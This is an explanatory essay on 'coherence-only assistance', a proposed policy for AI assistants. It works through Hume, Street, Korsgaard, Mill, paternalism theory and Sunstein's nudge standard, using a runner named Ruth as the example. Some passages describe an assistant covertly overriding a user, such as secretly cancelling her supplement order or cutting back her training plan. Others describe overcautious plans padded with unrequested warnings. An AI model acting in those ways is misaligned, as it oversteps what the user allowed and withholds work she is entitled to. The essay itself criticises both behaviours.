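# Coherence-only assistance: AI that corrects users' means and inconsistencies but not their ends

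## What the policy tells an assistant to do

Coherence-only assistance is a proposed policy for AI assistants. An assistant following it helps people pursue whatever goals they have and does not correct the goals themselves. It corrects people only when they neglect something a goal requires, when their goals conflict, or when they are wrong about what will achieve a goal.

No single text sets out the policy. Its parts come from David Hume's account of reason and desire, the philosophy of paternalism, and research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve the people they are meant to serve. The most similar published ideas are a guideline in the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's description of how ChatGPT and its other models should behave, and the "artificial ethics assistant". *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) discusses the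 latter alongside earlier proposals such as Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor.

In this policy, an end is something a person wants for its own sake and not as a way to get something else. For example, running a particular race can be an end, while buying shoes for it is usually only a means. The policy depends on using the word carefully, but writers on alignment often blur the different things a person might want from a machine. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that they rarely deal explicitly with the difference between values and preferences, and that desires and intentions also turn up as possible goals.

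### A runner with six weeks to go

Suppose a user named Ruth asks an assistant for a training plan because she wants to run a hard mountain race in six weeks. She has an injured knee tendon and is taking a supplement that she believes will heal it before the race. The organisers want a doctor's certificate of heart health two weeks before race day. Ruth mentions this but has made no appointment. She also wants to take her father back to his childhood village this summer, which will cost €2,000. The race will cost €900, including entry, travel and a hotel, and she has €2,400 to spend on both.

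The missing appointment is a means-end gap, which occurs when a person has an end and knows or could easily see what it requires, but neither plans to do it nor gives up the end. The assistant points out that Ruth cannot start without the certificate and that her plan includes no way to get one. She can close the gap by seeing a doctor or by dropping the race, and under the policy the assistant favours neither.

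Ruth's budget illustrates inconsistent ends, meaning ends or preferences that a person cannot satisfy together or that form no stable ranking. The two trips cost €2,900, which is €500 more than she has. Before calling this a conflict, the assistant should look for a cheaper way to do both. If a shared car and a campsite bring the race down to €400, she has just enough money, and the problem was with the means she had chosen. If there is no cheaper way, the assistant shows her the calculation and lets her decide what to give up. Her ranking would be unstable if she preferred the race to the village, the village to a quiet summer at home, and the quiet summer to the race. Whichever she picked, she would prefer something else, and the assistant could only show her that her preferences form a circle.

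Ruth has a false instrumental belief about the supplement, meaning she is mistaken about what will bring about her end. Suppose good trials of the supplement have found no effect on tendons. The assistant tells Ruth this, and says her knee will therefore probably still be injured on the day.

Ruth now books the doctor, moves the trip with her father to next year and stops buying the supplement. She also decides to race on the bad knee, knowing that it will hurt and that she may lose the next season. Most coaches would advise against this, and the assistant would recommend a later race if she asked. It still writes her the best six-week plan it can for someone who intends to start the race. This is deference, which means helping with the user's end as the user states it after any correction, whatever the assistant or its maker thinks of it. Making the plan deliberately timid or adding a new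 warning every week would fall short of deference.

Nothing Ruth has said shows that a healthy knee is one of her ends. If she had said that she hopes to run into her seventies, running the race and keeping her knee healthy would be inconsistent ends, and the assistant would have to point out the conflict. It may ask whether she has such a hope, but it must not assume that she does.

### The procedure

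The same conduct can be set down as a sequence of steps. The sequence is a reconstruction and has no single published source.

1. Identify the end. If the request leaves it unclear what the user wants for its own sake, ask.
2. Check the means. Look for anything the end requires that the user has not planned to do.
3. Check for conflicts with the other ends the user has expressed.
4. Check the instrumental beliefs, that is, whether the steps the user has chosen will do what the user expects.
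5. Report what these checks turn up, with the reasons.
6. Let the user decide, which includes deciding to change nothing.
7. Help with what the user has decided.

For most requests, the assistant finds no problem when it runs the checks, and it helps. Identifying the user's end can be harder than it seems. A training plan is only a means. Ruth might want, for its own sake, to run this race, to spend a day in the mountains with friends, or to prove that she has recovered, and an injured knee matters differently to each of these ends.

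O'Neill and colleagues give a similar list for moral decisions, using the example of Flora, a diner who wants to eat ethically. Flora may fail to live up to a view she already holds, as when she has concluded that she should be a vegetarian but orders the roast beef. She may misapply her values because she has a fact wrong, such as the carbon footprint of local beef compared with imported salmon. Or she may doubt the values themselves. O'Neill and colleagues concentrate on misapplied values and judge any improvement by the user's own standards. They also describe an assistant that looks for apparent conflicts within a person's moral beliefs. The coherence-only policy doesn't cover Flora's doubts about her values unless she asks for help thinking them through.

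### Hume's two kinds of unreasonable passion

Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) is the classic statement of the view that reason can find fault with beliefs and means but never with ends. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argued that reason only discovers facts and relations of cause and effect. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt. The arithmetic shows him how much to pay, but it could not have made him want to pay. A passion, Hume's word for both desires and emotions, does not represent anything. In this respect, being angry is like being thirsty or being more than five feet tall. A passion therefore cannot be false, and because reason deals only with truth and falsehood, it cannot find fault with a passion.

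Hume thought a passion could still go wrong in two ways, both through the judgements that accompany it. The passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may misjudge causes and effects and choose means that are insufficient for the end. Otherwise, he thought, the understanding can neither justify nor condemn a passion. He even held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger does not offend against reason.

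Ruth's supplement fits the account of insufficient means exactly. Hume also predicted that once people see that a means will not work, they stop wanting it, with no struggle between reason and desire. If he is right, an assistant that wants to correct a false instrumental belief only has to state the facts convincingly.

The policy's other corrections have less support in the passage. Hume called a passion unreasonable only when it involved a false judgement. Ruth knows about the medical certificate, so her failure to book an appointment involves none. Hume also offered no rule for ends that conflict, and he even denied that it is contrary to reason to knowingly prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater. Defending these corrections requires a further premise, such as that a person who really has an end is committed to the means. The philosopher Sharon Street's Humean constructivism is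 one attempt to supply such a premise. It holds that what a person has reason to do depends wholly on what follows from that person's own values.

Hume's account covers a kind of false belief that the policy does not. Suppose Ruth wants to run this race for its own sake, partly because she wrongly believes that her grandfather founded it. Her desire rests on a false supposition in Hume's sense, but her belief is not about what will bring something about, so it does not meet the policy's definition of a false instrumental belief. If her real end is to honour her grandfather, the policy does cover her mistake, because she wrongly believes that running this race is a good way to honour him.

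### Instructions, informed preferences and welfare

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things an AI system might align with, and three of them help show where the policy fits. A system aligned with *instructions* does what the user tells it to do. Gabriel illustrates the danger with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. An instruction-following system would write Ruth's training plan and leave out the certificate, because she asked only for training.

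A system that aligns with *informed preferences* does what the user would want if rational and informed. This involves much more correction than the coherence-only policy, though the two look similar. Full information includes everything that might sway Ruth, such as what ten years with a ruined knee are like, and some of it might change what she wants for its own sake. The coherence-only policy covers only the facts that bear on ends she already has. The two also differ over who decides. A system that follows informed preferences must work out what an imagined, better-informed Ruth would want and then act on it. Under the coherence-only policy, the actual Ruth hears the correction and is free to ignore it.

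A system that aligns with *well-being* does what is objectively best for the user. Health, security and relationships count whether or not the user cares about them, so Ruth would probably get a plan for physiotherapy. Some philosophers similarly hold that rationality itself requires worthwhile ends. As Gabriel reports their view, a person who devotes their life to counting blades of grass is irrational. An assistant under the coherence-only policy would ask whether the counting conflicts with anything else the person wants, and then suggest a better way to count, such as dividing the field into squares.

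*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that following people's choices is not enough, because their preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Preferences are adaptive when people have learned to want little because they could expect little. The coherence-only policy deals with preferences that are underspecified or rest on a mistake about means, but it has no remedy for a harmful or adaptive preference that fits with everything else the person wants.

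### Telling the user and acting for the user

Because the assistant volunteers corrections, the policy invites comparison with paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without consent, and does so only because this will promote the other's good. Philosophers then divide paternalism by its target:

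- *Means paternalism* interferes with someone's choice, for their own good, only to help them reach their own ends. The means paternalist may restrain a man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float to the ground.
- *Ends paternalism* interferes with someone's choice, for their own good, by the standard of ends they do not hold. The ends paternalist may also restrain a man who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.
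- *Soft paternalism* turns on whether the choice is voluntary and informed. In John Stuart Mill's example a man is about to cross a damaged bridge. The soft paternalist may stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, and must let him go if he does.

Thoma (2023) stresses in *Merely Means Paternalist?* that means paternalism can override a fully voluntary choice if the choice stems from bad judgement about means. Under the coherence-only policy, an assistant also corrects judgements about means, as well as conflicts between ends. After the correction, the policy is closer to soft paternalism as the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described it, which allows one to inform people and point out defects in their reasoning but then requires one to respect a voluntary choice.

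Whether telling Ruth about the supplement is paternalism depends on the definition. It is not paternalism by the encyclopedia's conditions, since accurate information takes away none of her liberty. Under Thoma's broader definition, even a measure that leaves every option open can be paternalistic if it shows a lack of deference to people's judgement about their own affairs, so an unrequested correction might count as a mild case.

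As stated, the coherence-only policy lets the assistant tell Ruth about a mistake but not correct it for her, even when the correction is right. If it cancelled the supplement through her shopping account or cut back her hill sessions to spare her knee, without telling her, it would be acting on a corrected version of her wishes. Some technical work has this structure. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes methods that infer what people want from their behaviour while trying to filter out cognitive biases, and suggests that these might be seen as attempts to recover informed preferences. The person may never learn what the filter removed.

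Delegation complicates this, because an assistant that acts must fill in steps the user didn't specify. OpenAI says the assistant may take actions that are logically necessary for a request without waiting for approval, though it should mention them, and should seek confirmation for actions that go beyond what the request clearly implies. This distinction also works well for the coherence-only policy. If Ruth has told the assistant to handle everything needed to get her to the start, booking the doctor is part of the job, but cancelling the supplement is not, because that would replace a means she chose.

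### "Minimal" and "universal"

Calling the policy minimal means claiming that it requires the least correction that still counts as help. An assistant that corrected less would sometimes work hard on a plan that it can see will fail by the user's own standards, such as a training schedule for a race that Ruth cannot enter. If it corrected more, it would be applying someone else's standards. The claim is open to dispute, not least because an inconsistency can usually be resolved in several ways, an objection that the economist Robert Sugden and others have raised against means paternalism.

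Calling the policy universal means that the same rule applies to every user, whatever their ends. OpenAI has a nearly identical rule under the heading "Highlight possible misalignments", which asks the assistant to note briefly when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. But OpenAI also asks the assistant to assume, by default, that those goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. In OpenAI's own example, a user remarks that the Earth is flat, and the assistant gently mentions the scientific consensus, although nothing the user is doing depends on it. Under the coherence-only policy, the assistant would bring up the shape of the Earth if the user were planning to navigate an ocean, or had asked.

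In December 2025, OpenAI also added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Under these principles, the model should, among other things, refuse to take part in dangerous activities. The coherence-only policy as stated doesn't distinguish by age, so a fifteen-year-old with Ruth's knee and determination would get the same corrections, followed by the same training plan.

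## The argument from what valuing anything involves

The policy needs a reason why a person who has an end should be committed to the means, and Hume gave none. Sharon Street offered one in "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008) and developed it in papers from 2009, 2010 and 2012. In her view, things are valuable because people value them, and commitment to the means is part of valuing an end. If she is right, an assistant that points out a neglected means is holding users to a standard they have already set for themselves. Street was writing about people's reasons, so any conclusion about assistants is an extension of her work.

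### The trip to Rome

Street's example is a traveller who makes three judgements: she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, a plane is the only way to do it, and she has no reason at all to get on a plane. Street holds that nobody can make all three "at the same time, in full consciousness". Someone who claims to is not reasoning badly about Rome. She does not really judge that she has conclusive reason to go, just as a man without children is not a parent, whatever he calls himself. Berker (2013), in *Applications in Metaethics*, breaks the argument into stages, which run roughly as follows:

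1. To value something is to judge that one has reason to pursue it.
2. If the traveller judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome, knows that flying is the only way, and attends to both, she also judges that she has a reason to fly.
3. If flying is the only way but she doesn't know it, she still has a reason to fly by her own lights. Her judgement about Rome, together with the facts, sets that standard.
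4. A person has a reason when the judgement that she has it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons.
5. So the traveller has a reason to fly, whether or not she knows it.

The second step supports correcting means-end gaps, and the third supports correcting false instrumental beliefs. Street addresses inconsistent ends with a separate rule. Greif (2025) explains in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that, under this rule, nobody can judge both that they have a reason to do something and that they have no reason to do it. This excludes contradictions, but critics dispute whether it helps anyone choose between two ends that only compete for the same money.

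The condition about full consciousness matters because it means people can break Street's standard when they are not paying attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes a worry that if a standard is part of an activity, nobody engaged in the activity can break it. If that were true of Street's standard, an assistant would have no mistakes to correct. Ruth, the runner with the injured knee, knew about the medical certificate and knew that she had no appointment, but she may never have put the two together, and an assistant can do that for her.

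If she said she saw no reason at all to get the certificate, the second step would imply that she does not value running the race. Perhaps she only enjoys planning it. In that case the assistant was wrong about her end and should ask what she does want. More likely, she would agree that she ought to book but keep putting it off. She would then be failing by a standard she accepts, so a reminder would be fair.

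### Valuing and wanting

The argument applies to valuing, but not to every kind of wanting. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a summary of Street's paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes her case of a man whose diseased leg will threaten his life unless a surgeon amputates it. If he values his life, he has reason to have the operation. But he can desire both to live and to keep the leg, because a desire, as Street uses the word, sets no standard for other desires. In a 2012 passage quoted in Walden's *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018), she adds that valuing has a more complex structure than desiring. A desire for a doughnut concerns one thing, whereas someone who values a friendship sees the fact that her friend lent her a car two months ago as a reason to do the friend a favour today.

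An assistant that treated every "I want" as a commitment would therefore correct too much. Greif, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, points out that Street also words the principle about means in different ways. In some versions, only a conclusive reason for an end gives someone a reason to take the means, and in others any reason does. If any reason is enough, a user who mentions that it would be nice to speak Italian some day already has a reason to study it, and an assistant could find a gap between a user's ends and means in almost any conversation.

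Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, argues that Street still owes an account of what claims about reasons mean. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, try to provide one, using Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above all else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street thinks Ann has a reason to buy one because this follows from Ann's practical point of view. Schwartz and Velasco reply that when Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators, not about herself, and that her reasoning ends in a decision to buy a calculator, not in a statement about her reasons. In their revised definition, Ann ought to buy a calculator if her plans and beliefs entail buying one, meaning that she buys one in every possible situation in which her beliefs are true and she carries out her plans.

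An assistant could come close to checking this, but strict entailment rarely singles out one action. Someone who wants to get to Amarillo could drive, take the bus or walk. Schwartz and Velasco suggest a looser version that ranks the options by how well they satisfy the person's values and beliefs overall, including any concern for convenience and safety. To apply this version, an assistant would need to know much more about users than the one end they mentioned. It would also have to correct their false beliefs first. Otherwise, if Ruth plans to heal her knee and believes that only the supplement can do it, her plans and beliefs entail buying more of it.

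### Why the person's own standpoint should settle the matter

Street says that her argument assumes no particular values. Berker disagrees, and tests the claim with a case in which one person judges another's reasons. Suppose Ruth's coach judges that she has conclusive reason to protect her knee, and resting is the only way to do it. From the coach's standpoint, Ruth has a reason to rest, but it doesn't follow that she actually has one. The first three steps work as well for the coach as for the traveller, so the argument needs a further assumption to explain why a person's standpoint determines their own reasons but not anyone else's. Berker does not deny Street's conclusion, only that she can reach it without a substantive view about reasons.

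Street defends the fourth step largely by arguing against the alternative, that some things are valuable whatever anyone values. Guardo summarises her "Darwinian dilemma" in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. If it had no connection with independent truths about value, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if people's judgements matched those truths. The claim that it equipped people to detect those truths is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a better one is that certain attitudes spread because they led our ancestors to act in ways that helped them reproduce. Someone unconvinced by the dilemma can still accept the first three steps and agree that an assistant should mention the plane. But they will think people also have reasons to adopt better ends, and the argument gives them no reason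 to limit correction to means and consistency.

Guardo's paper also raises a difficulty for correcting false instrumental beliefs. Street applies her theory to reasons for belief, which therefore depend on a person's own standards of evidence. Guardo imagines a believer named Shannon, who is not bound by the usual criteria for comparing scientific hypotheses. Suppose Ruth likewise gives no weight to medical trials, and this fits everything else she thinks about evidence. She still has a reason to stop buying the supplement, because it doesn't work, but she may have no reason to believe the assistant when it tells her that it doesn't. The correction relies on standards of evidence that nearly everyone shares but that are not part of valuing as such.

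### Coherent people with terrible or bizarre ends

Street calls her account of valuing formal, meaning that it describes what valuing anything involves without assuming that anyone values some particular thing. Greif recounts Street's example of two simple organisms, one that values only its survival and one that values only its death. When both come upon a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to leave it alone and the second has a reason to eat it, and neither is wrong to value what it values.

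The human equivalent is an ideally coherent eccentric, an imagined person whose values are repugnant or bizarre but free of inconsistency and factual error. The usual example, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard discussed in 1999, is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims solely to maximise the suffering of others. Street accepts that such a person is possible and that he would have reason to torture people. She isn't defending torture, and his victims would have excellent reasons to stop him. But she claims that he is not confused, so nobody could argue him out of it by pointing to an inconsistency. A coherence-only assistant could tell him that his methods were inefficient, but it would have nothing else to correct.

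Street reassures readers that real people share a human nature, so their reasons overlap a great deal. Some philosophers sympathetic to Hume want more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Lenman holds that deliberation with others in a community must rule out torture for fun. Lenman's view goes beyond the individual's standpoint, which is all a coherence-only assistant consults.

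The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a stranger eccentric, a man who cares about his pain in the ordinary way, except that he does not care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this clearly irrational, but in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) Street argued that it seems less so when one imagines the man in detail. She considers two versions of him, as Chappell explains in "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). In one, the man's indifference vanishes when Tuesday arrives, and he regrets the painful operation he has scheduled, so his earlier self and his Tuesday self are effectively in conflict. In the other, he remains indifferent on the day and feels the pain with calm detachment. This second man is very odd, but it is hard to say what he has got wrong.

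Chappell objects that the second man doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, so he has a fairly ordinary preference for having pain when it will bother him least. A proper test would keep the suffering the same, so Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, while falsely believing it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever. This weakens Street's defence, because the detail that made the man seem reasonable also changed what he would experience. But it doesn't show that a man who chooses Tuesday is incoherent. He neglects no means to his ends, and his ends don't conflict, so a coherence-only assistant would make the booking.

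The man who regrets his operation is harder for the policy, because his earlier and later selves are each coherent but conflict with each other. Street tests for coherence among the things a person values at a given time. Greif objects that this makes it impossible to judge past selves properly. A former member of the Ku Klux Klan may deeply regret having joined, but if nothing he valued at the time counted decisively against it, Street must say that he had no conclusive reason to stay out. Greif extends the point to future selves. An assistant may tell Ruth that many injured runners regret racing, if that is true and she might care. But if she does not now care about what she will value at seventy, Street's argument gives no basis for calling her plan inconsistent.

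Greif also doubts that Street's theory can distinguish betraying one's values from changing them. In his example, a smoker learns that, given everything he cares about, he is putting too little weight on his health. The smoker says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking. He may be acting against his values, or he may have just revised them, and Greif sees nothing in the theory that would settle which. This is a serious problem for a theory of mistakes, but it matters little for the policy, because the assistant defers in either case once it has made its point.

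### Korsgaard's argument that everyone must value humanity

Christine Korsgaard, who defends a Kantian form of constructivism, thinks Caligula is confused. She agrees with Street that value comes from valuing. But in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she argued that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, by which she means the capacity for rational choice.

Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer by relying on some conception of who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Camille, who is an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and who has obligations in each role. These roles bind her only because she endorses them on reflection. Korsgaard concludes that if Camille's endorsement can make things worth doing, she must value the capacity that lets her endorse them,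 both in herself and in other people. On her view, a Mafioso who lives by loyalty to his family therefore fails by his own standards, even if he never notices.

If Korsgaard is right, the coherence-only policy, as worded, requires far more correction than it seems to. Every user with any end at all would be committed to valuing humanity, so every plan to exploit or deceive someone would involve inconsistent ends. The assistant would have to point this out to Caligula, to the Mafioso, and to a user who wanted help with a misleading job application, though it would still leave the decision to them.

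Street replied in "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012) that the claim "if you are an agent, you must value humanity" is ambiguous. It may mean that agents have a reason to value humanity that doesn't depend on anything they value, but constructivists deny that such reasons exist. Or it may be a point about the concept of an agent, as "parents must have children" is about the concept of a parent. In that case, someone who doesn't value humanity isn't an agent, but hasn't neglected a reason. According to the encyclopedia, other critics object that a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. For example, scarcity helps make diamonds valuable, but nobody has to value scarcity.

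Kantians can still use Street's principle about means against her. Some things, such as staying alive and being able to act, are necessary for almost any end. Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent must therefore value freedom and well-being. On this view, an assistant could mention a threat to Ruth's general ability to get things done, even if she had never mentioned her health. But showing that she must also care about other people requires a further argument, and someone may value one end so much that she would give up all the others for it.

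Walden argues that both sides overlook part of what guides people. In his example, Igor waits in line at a museum and never considers walking past the other visitors. He has absorbed a norm about queuing, which is neither one of his particular values nor a feature of practical reason itself. Walden thinks such norms can help determine what a person ought to do. If so, an assistant that looked only at Igor's ends might tell him that he would see the paintings sooner by pushing in, and miss the norm in his own standpoint that rules this out.

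### Enoch, Kolodny and moral error theory

David Enoch's "shmagency" objection, first published in 2006, targets attempts to derive reasons from what it takes to be an agent. Enoch imagines someone who grants that agents must meet certain standards but is happy to be a "shmagent", something much like an agent but without those standards, and asks why this person should care that he doesn't qualify as an agent. The usual reply is that agency is inescapable, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one. Enoch answered in 2011 that inescapability doesn't provide a reason either. If kidnappers force someone to play chess, it doesn't follow that she has a reason to try to win.

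The shmagent objection is less of a problem for Street than for Korsgaard. Street claims only that people who value things have reasons as a result, not that anyone must value things, so she doesn't need to show that the shmagent has reason to value anything. This also means she can't criticise people who "want" to reach Rome in some sense that involves no interest in getting there. But few people who ask an assistant about flights "want" to reach their destination in that sense.

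In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Niko Kolodny questions whether people have any reason to be coherent, a doubt that bears more directly on the policy. If Ruth had no good reason to race, it is hard to see why she should book the doctor or drop the race just to be coherent. In Kolodny's view, rational requirements have no authority of their own. They seem to have it only because a person who believes she has a reason for the end will think she has a reason for the means.

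Street can accept much of this. In her theory, Ruth's reason to see the doctor comes from valuing the race, not from a separate duty to be consistent. She and Kolodny disagree about whether valuing the race is enough to give Ruth a reason to run it, which brings the dispute back to the fourth step. But Kolodny's doubt suggests a restriction on the policy. If Ruth's preferences between the race, the village and a quiet summer were circular, that would matter only if she had to choose between them. Otherwise, making them consistent would serve none of her ends, and an assistant that insisted on it would be imposing its maker's preference for order.

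A moral error theorist goes further and holds that all moral claims are false, because they describe requirements that don't exist. J. L. Mackie defended this view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He rejected the idea that some actions are required whatever anyone wants, but he accepted advice of the form "if you want X, do Y", which depends only on the person wanting X and on Y bringing it about. Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), likewise gave up moral obligations and kept reasons that depend on a person's own ends. Jonas Olson's *Moral Error Theory* (2014) shows how this can be consistent. Olson argues that a claim about such a reason reduces to ordinary facts about what would satisfy the person's desires, so it involves none of the mysterious requirements that error theorists reject.

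The drawback of this rescue is that if "Ruth has a reason to see the doctor" means only that seeing the doctor would help get her what she wants, Ruth can agree and still not be moved to go. Bart Streumer's *Unbelievable Errors* (2017) extends error theory to all normative judgements, which would leave no genuine reasons to take the means to one's ends. Even so, an assistant could tell Ruth that she can't start without the certificate, that the supplement doesn't work and that she is €500 short, all without using the word "reason" or "should". It could therefore still make these corrections even if Street's theory is false.

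### From the user's reasons to a rule for assistants

Even if every step of Street's argument is sound, it shows only that Ruth has a reason to get the certificate and a reason to stop buying the supplement. Concluding that an assistant should correct these mistakes and nothing else requires a further premise about what assistants are for, such as that they should help people act on the reasons they actually have.

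Constructivism can't supply this premise, because it applies to designers too. A designer who cares most about people's freedom to run their own lives may have reason to build a coherence-only assistant. One who cares most about health may have reason to build an assistant that urges users to take rest days. If both designers are coherent and well informed, Street has no grounds to call either mistaken. So the premise is one of the designer's own values, and an assistant that treats all its users' ends alike does so because its designer wanted it to.

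The theory gives some support to the "nothing else" part of the policy. If Street is right, an assistant that tells a coherent grass-counter he has a reason to find a better hobby is saying something false. A designer who wants the assistant to be truthful should leave that correction out. But the assistant could still ask whether he had tried gardening, mention that his family misses him, or refuse to help him count, without making a false claim about his reasons. Deference forbids some of this conduct, but the facts about the grass-counter's reasons don't show that the designer must forbid it.

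One might try to derive the premise from the concept of assistance, much as Street derives hers from the concept of valuing, by arguing that something that steers people towards ends they do not hold is not assisting them. But Enoch's question is harder to answer here, because a company can easily build a tutor, a coach or a guardian instead of an assistant, whereas people may be unable to opt out of agency. The company needs a reason to prefer the assistant, and the most common candidates are neutrality between ways of life and respect for the user's judgement.

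## The argument from neutrality and respect for the user's judgement

Liberals have long used both ideas to argue against governments that try to improve their citizens. Neither depends on a theory of what reasons are, so someone who believes in objective values can accept them as readily as someone who agrees with Street.

### Mill's unsafe bridge

The example of the damaged bridge comes from the last chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill says that if there is no time to warn a man about to cross, an onlooker may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, nobody except the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The onlooker should warn him and let him cross, unless the man is a child, delirious, or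 too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

An assistant talking with a user nearly always has time to warn them. Ruth's bad knee is also a risk rather than a certain disaster, so Mill would have the assistant warn her and let her decide. The specification in *SIGMA* (2026) similarly requires a model to point out any risks a person may have missed and then respect their choice.

Mill thought the law could require a warning label on poison for much the same reason, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. Mill's claim is a little too strong, because people sometimes prefer not to know things, such as the result of a genetic test. But a warning doesn't override anyone's will. Once warned, the man at the bridge still wants what he wanted before and knows more about how to get it.

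Mill's argument supports only part of the policy. He held that society may use advice, instruction and persuasion when someone's conduct concerns only himself. So a friend who thinks the race is foolish may try to talk Ruth out of it. Mill permits the assistant to warn Ruth, but he gives no reason why it should not also try to change what she wants. To find such a reason, we have to ask why anyone should defer to people's judgement about their own good.

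### Four grounds for deference

Thoma lists four common objections to paternalism: welfare consists in getting what one prefers, people know their own good best, authorities should be neutral about the good life, and overriding someone's judgement for their own good is wrong in itself. She argues that all four count less against means paternalism than against other kinds. But the four objections support different kinds of assistant.

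If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the preferences that matter are those about ends. Someone who wants a supplement only because they think it works is no better off for getting it if it doesn't. An assistant that kept quiet about the trials would therefore fail Ruth. But this argument also supports more interference than the policy allows. If Ruth ignored the explanation and kept buying the supplement, a designer who cared only about satisfying her preferences would have the assistant cancel the order without telling her.

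The claim that people know their own good best goes back to Mill, who thought that ordinary people know far more about their own lives than any outsider could. He also took a voluntary choice as evidence that the person finds what they chose desirable, or at least endurable. This fits the policy of correcting users' false beliefs before deferring to their choices, because a choice based on a false belief is poor evidence of what someone wants.

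But this ground depends on who knows more. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, points out that people who know how they feel may not know how they will feel. They may, for example, move to California wrongly expecting to be happier there. *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of Sunstein's recent work on AI, describes his case as resting on the idea that AI now knows people's biases, and even what they will want next year, better than they do. This ground would favour steering Ruth if an assistant could predict her regrets better than she could, and saying nothing in areas where the assistant knows less than she does. Thoma similarly says that a means paternalist must be confident of judging the means better than the person can.

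Neutrality about the good life fits the policy most closely, because the assistant judges each user's plan by that user's ends. Thoma suggests that neutrality should also extend to means. Suppose two roads lead equally well to someone's destination and she prefers the left one. Sending her down the other respects her goal but doesn't benefit her. The same applies to attitudes to risk. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally but prefers a smaller number for certain to a gamble on a larger one. If he chooses four cookies for certain over an even chance of ten or none, he gets one fewer on average, but he has made no mistake. So an assistant should tell Ruth when her training plan will fail, but it shouldn't move her from one sound plan to another or make her bolder or more cautious than she wants to be.

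Neutrality doesn't require any correction, though, since an assistant that never corrected anyone would also favour no way of life. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes a version of the liberal argument that can be extended to give a reason for correction. In the social contract tradition, the rules people live under must be justifiable to each of them, and Sugden holds that this means showing each person that a rule serves their interests as they see them. Almost anyone who makes plans could accept an assistant that warns them when a plan is going to fail, but a committed gambler could not accept one that discourages gambling.

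The idea that overriding someone's judgement is wrong in itself may support less correction than the policy requires. Thoma cites the philosopher Jonathan Quong, who considers paternalism insulting, and others who object that it intrudes on decisions that belong to the person. An experienced climber may feel insulted when an assistant asks whether she has packed a rope. How insulting a correction is depends partly on what it implies. Telling Ruth that she is being irrational judges her competence in a way that telling her what the trials found does not. The same idea also counts against repeating a warning she has understood, and it rules out secretly cancelling her order.

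Users can waive this protection. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein argues that respecting people's wish not to make a choice themselves is not paternalistic. By the same reasoning, an AI should stop correcting a user who asks it not to, and should give blunt advice about a user's goals if she asks for it.

None of the four grounds justifies the whole policy by itself. Neutrality and respect for the user's judgement are reasons for the assistant to leave the user's ends alone, but the reason to offer corrections at all is concern for the user's welfare, as the user sees it. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler tried to combine these concerns in a single standard.

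### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008) defends measures that steer people's choices without removing any options, such as reminders, labels and automatic enrolment in a pension plan. These nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sugden notes that the person nudged is supposed to be the judge, not the planner. Sunstein's favourite comparison is a GPS device, which finds the route after the driver has picked the destination. He accepts that this is mildly paternalistic, because the device is supposed to be better than the driver at finding the way. The "as judged by themselves" standard is meant only to restrain paternalism.

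Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, divides the cases into three groups:

- *People with clear preferences beforehand.* Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Edna keeps meaning to join her university's retirement plan and is glad when the university enrols her automatically.
- *People who struggle with self-control.* Joan would like to drink less, and finally cuts down when she learns that four out of five students drink no more than twice a month. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, and 70% said they did.
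- *People whose preferences come from the nudge.* Mary is happy with a cheap health plan if that is the default, but would be just as happy with an expensive one. Thomas has an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it.

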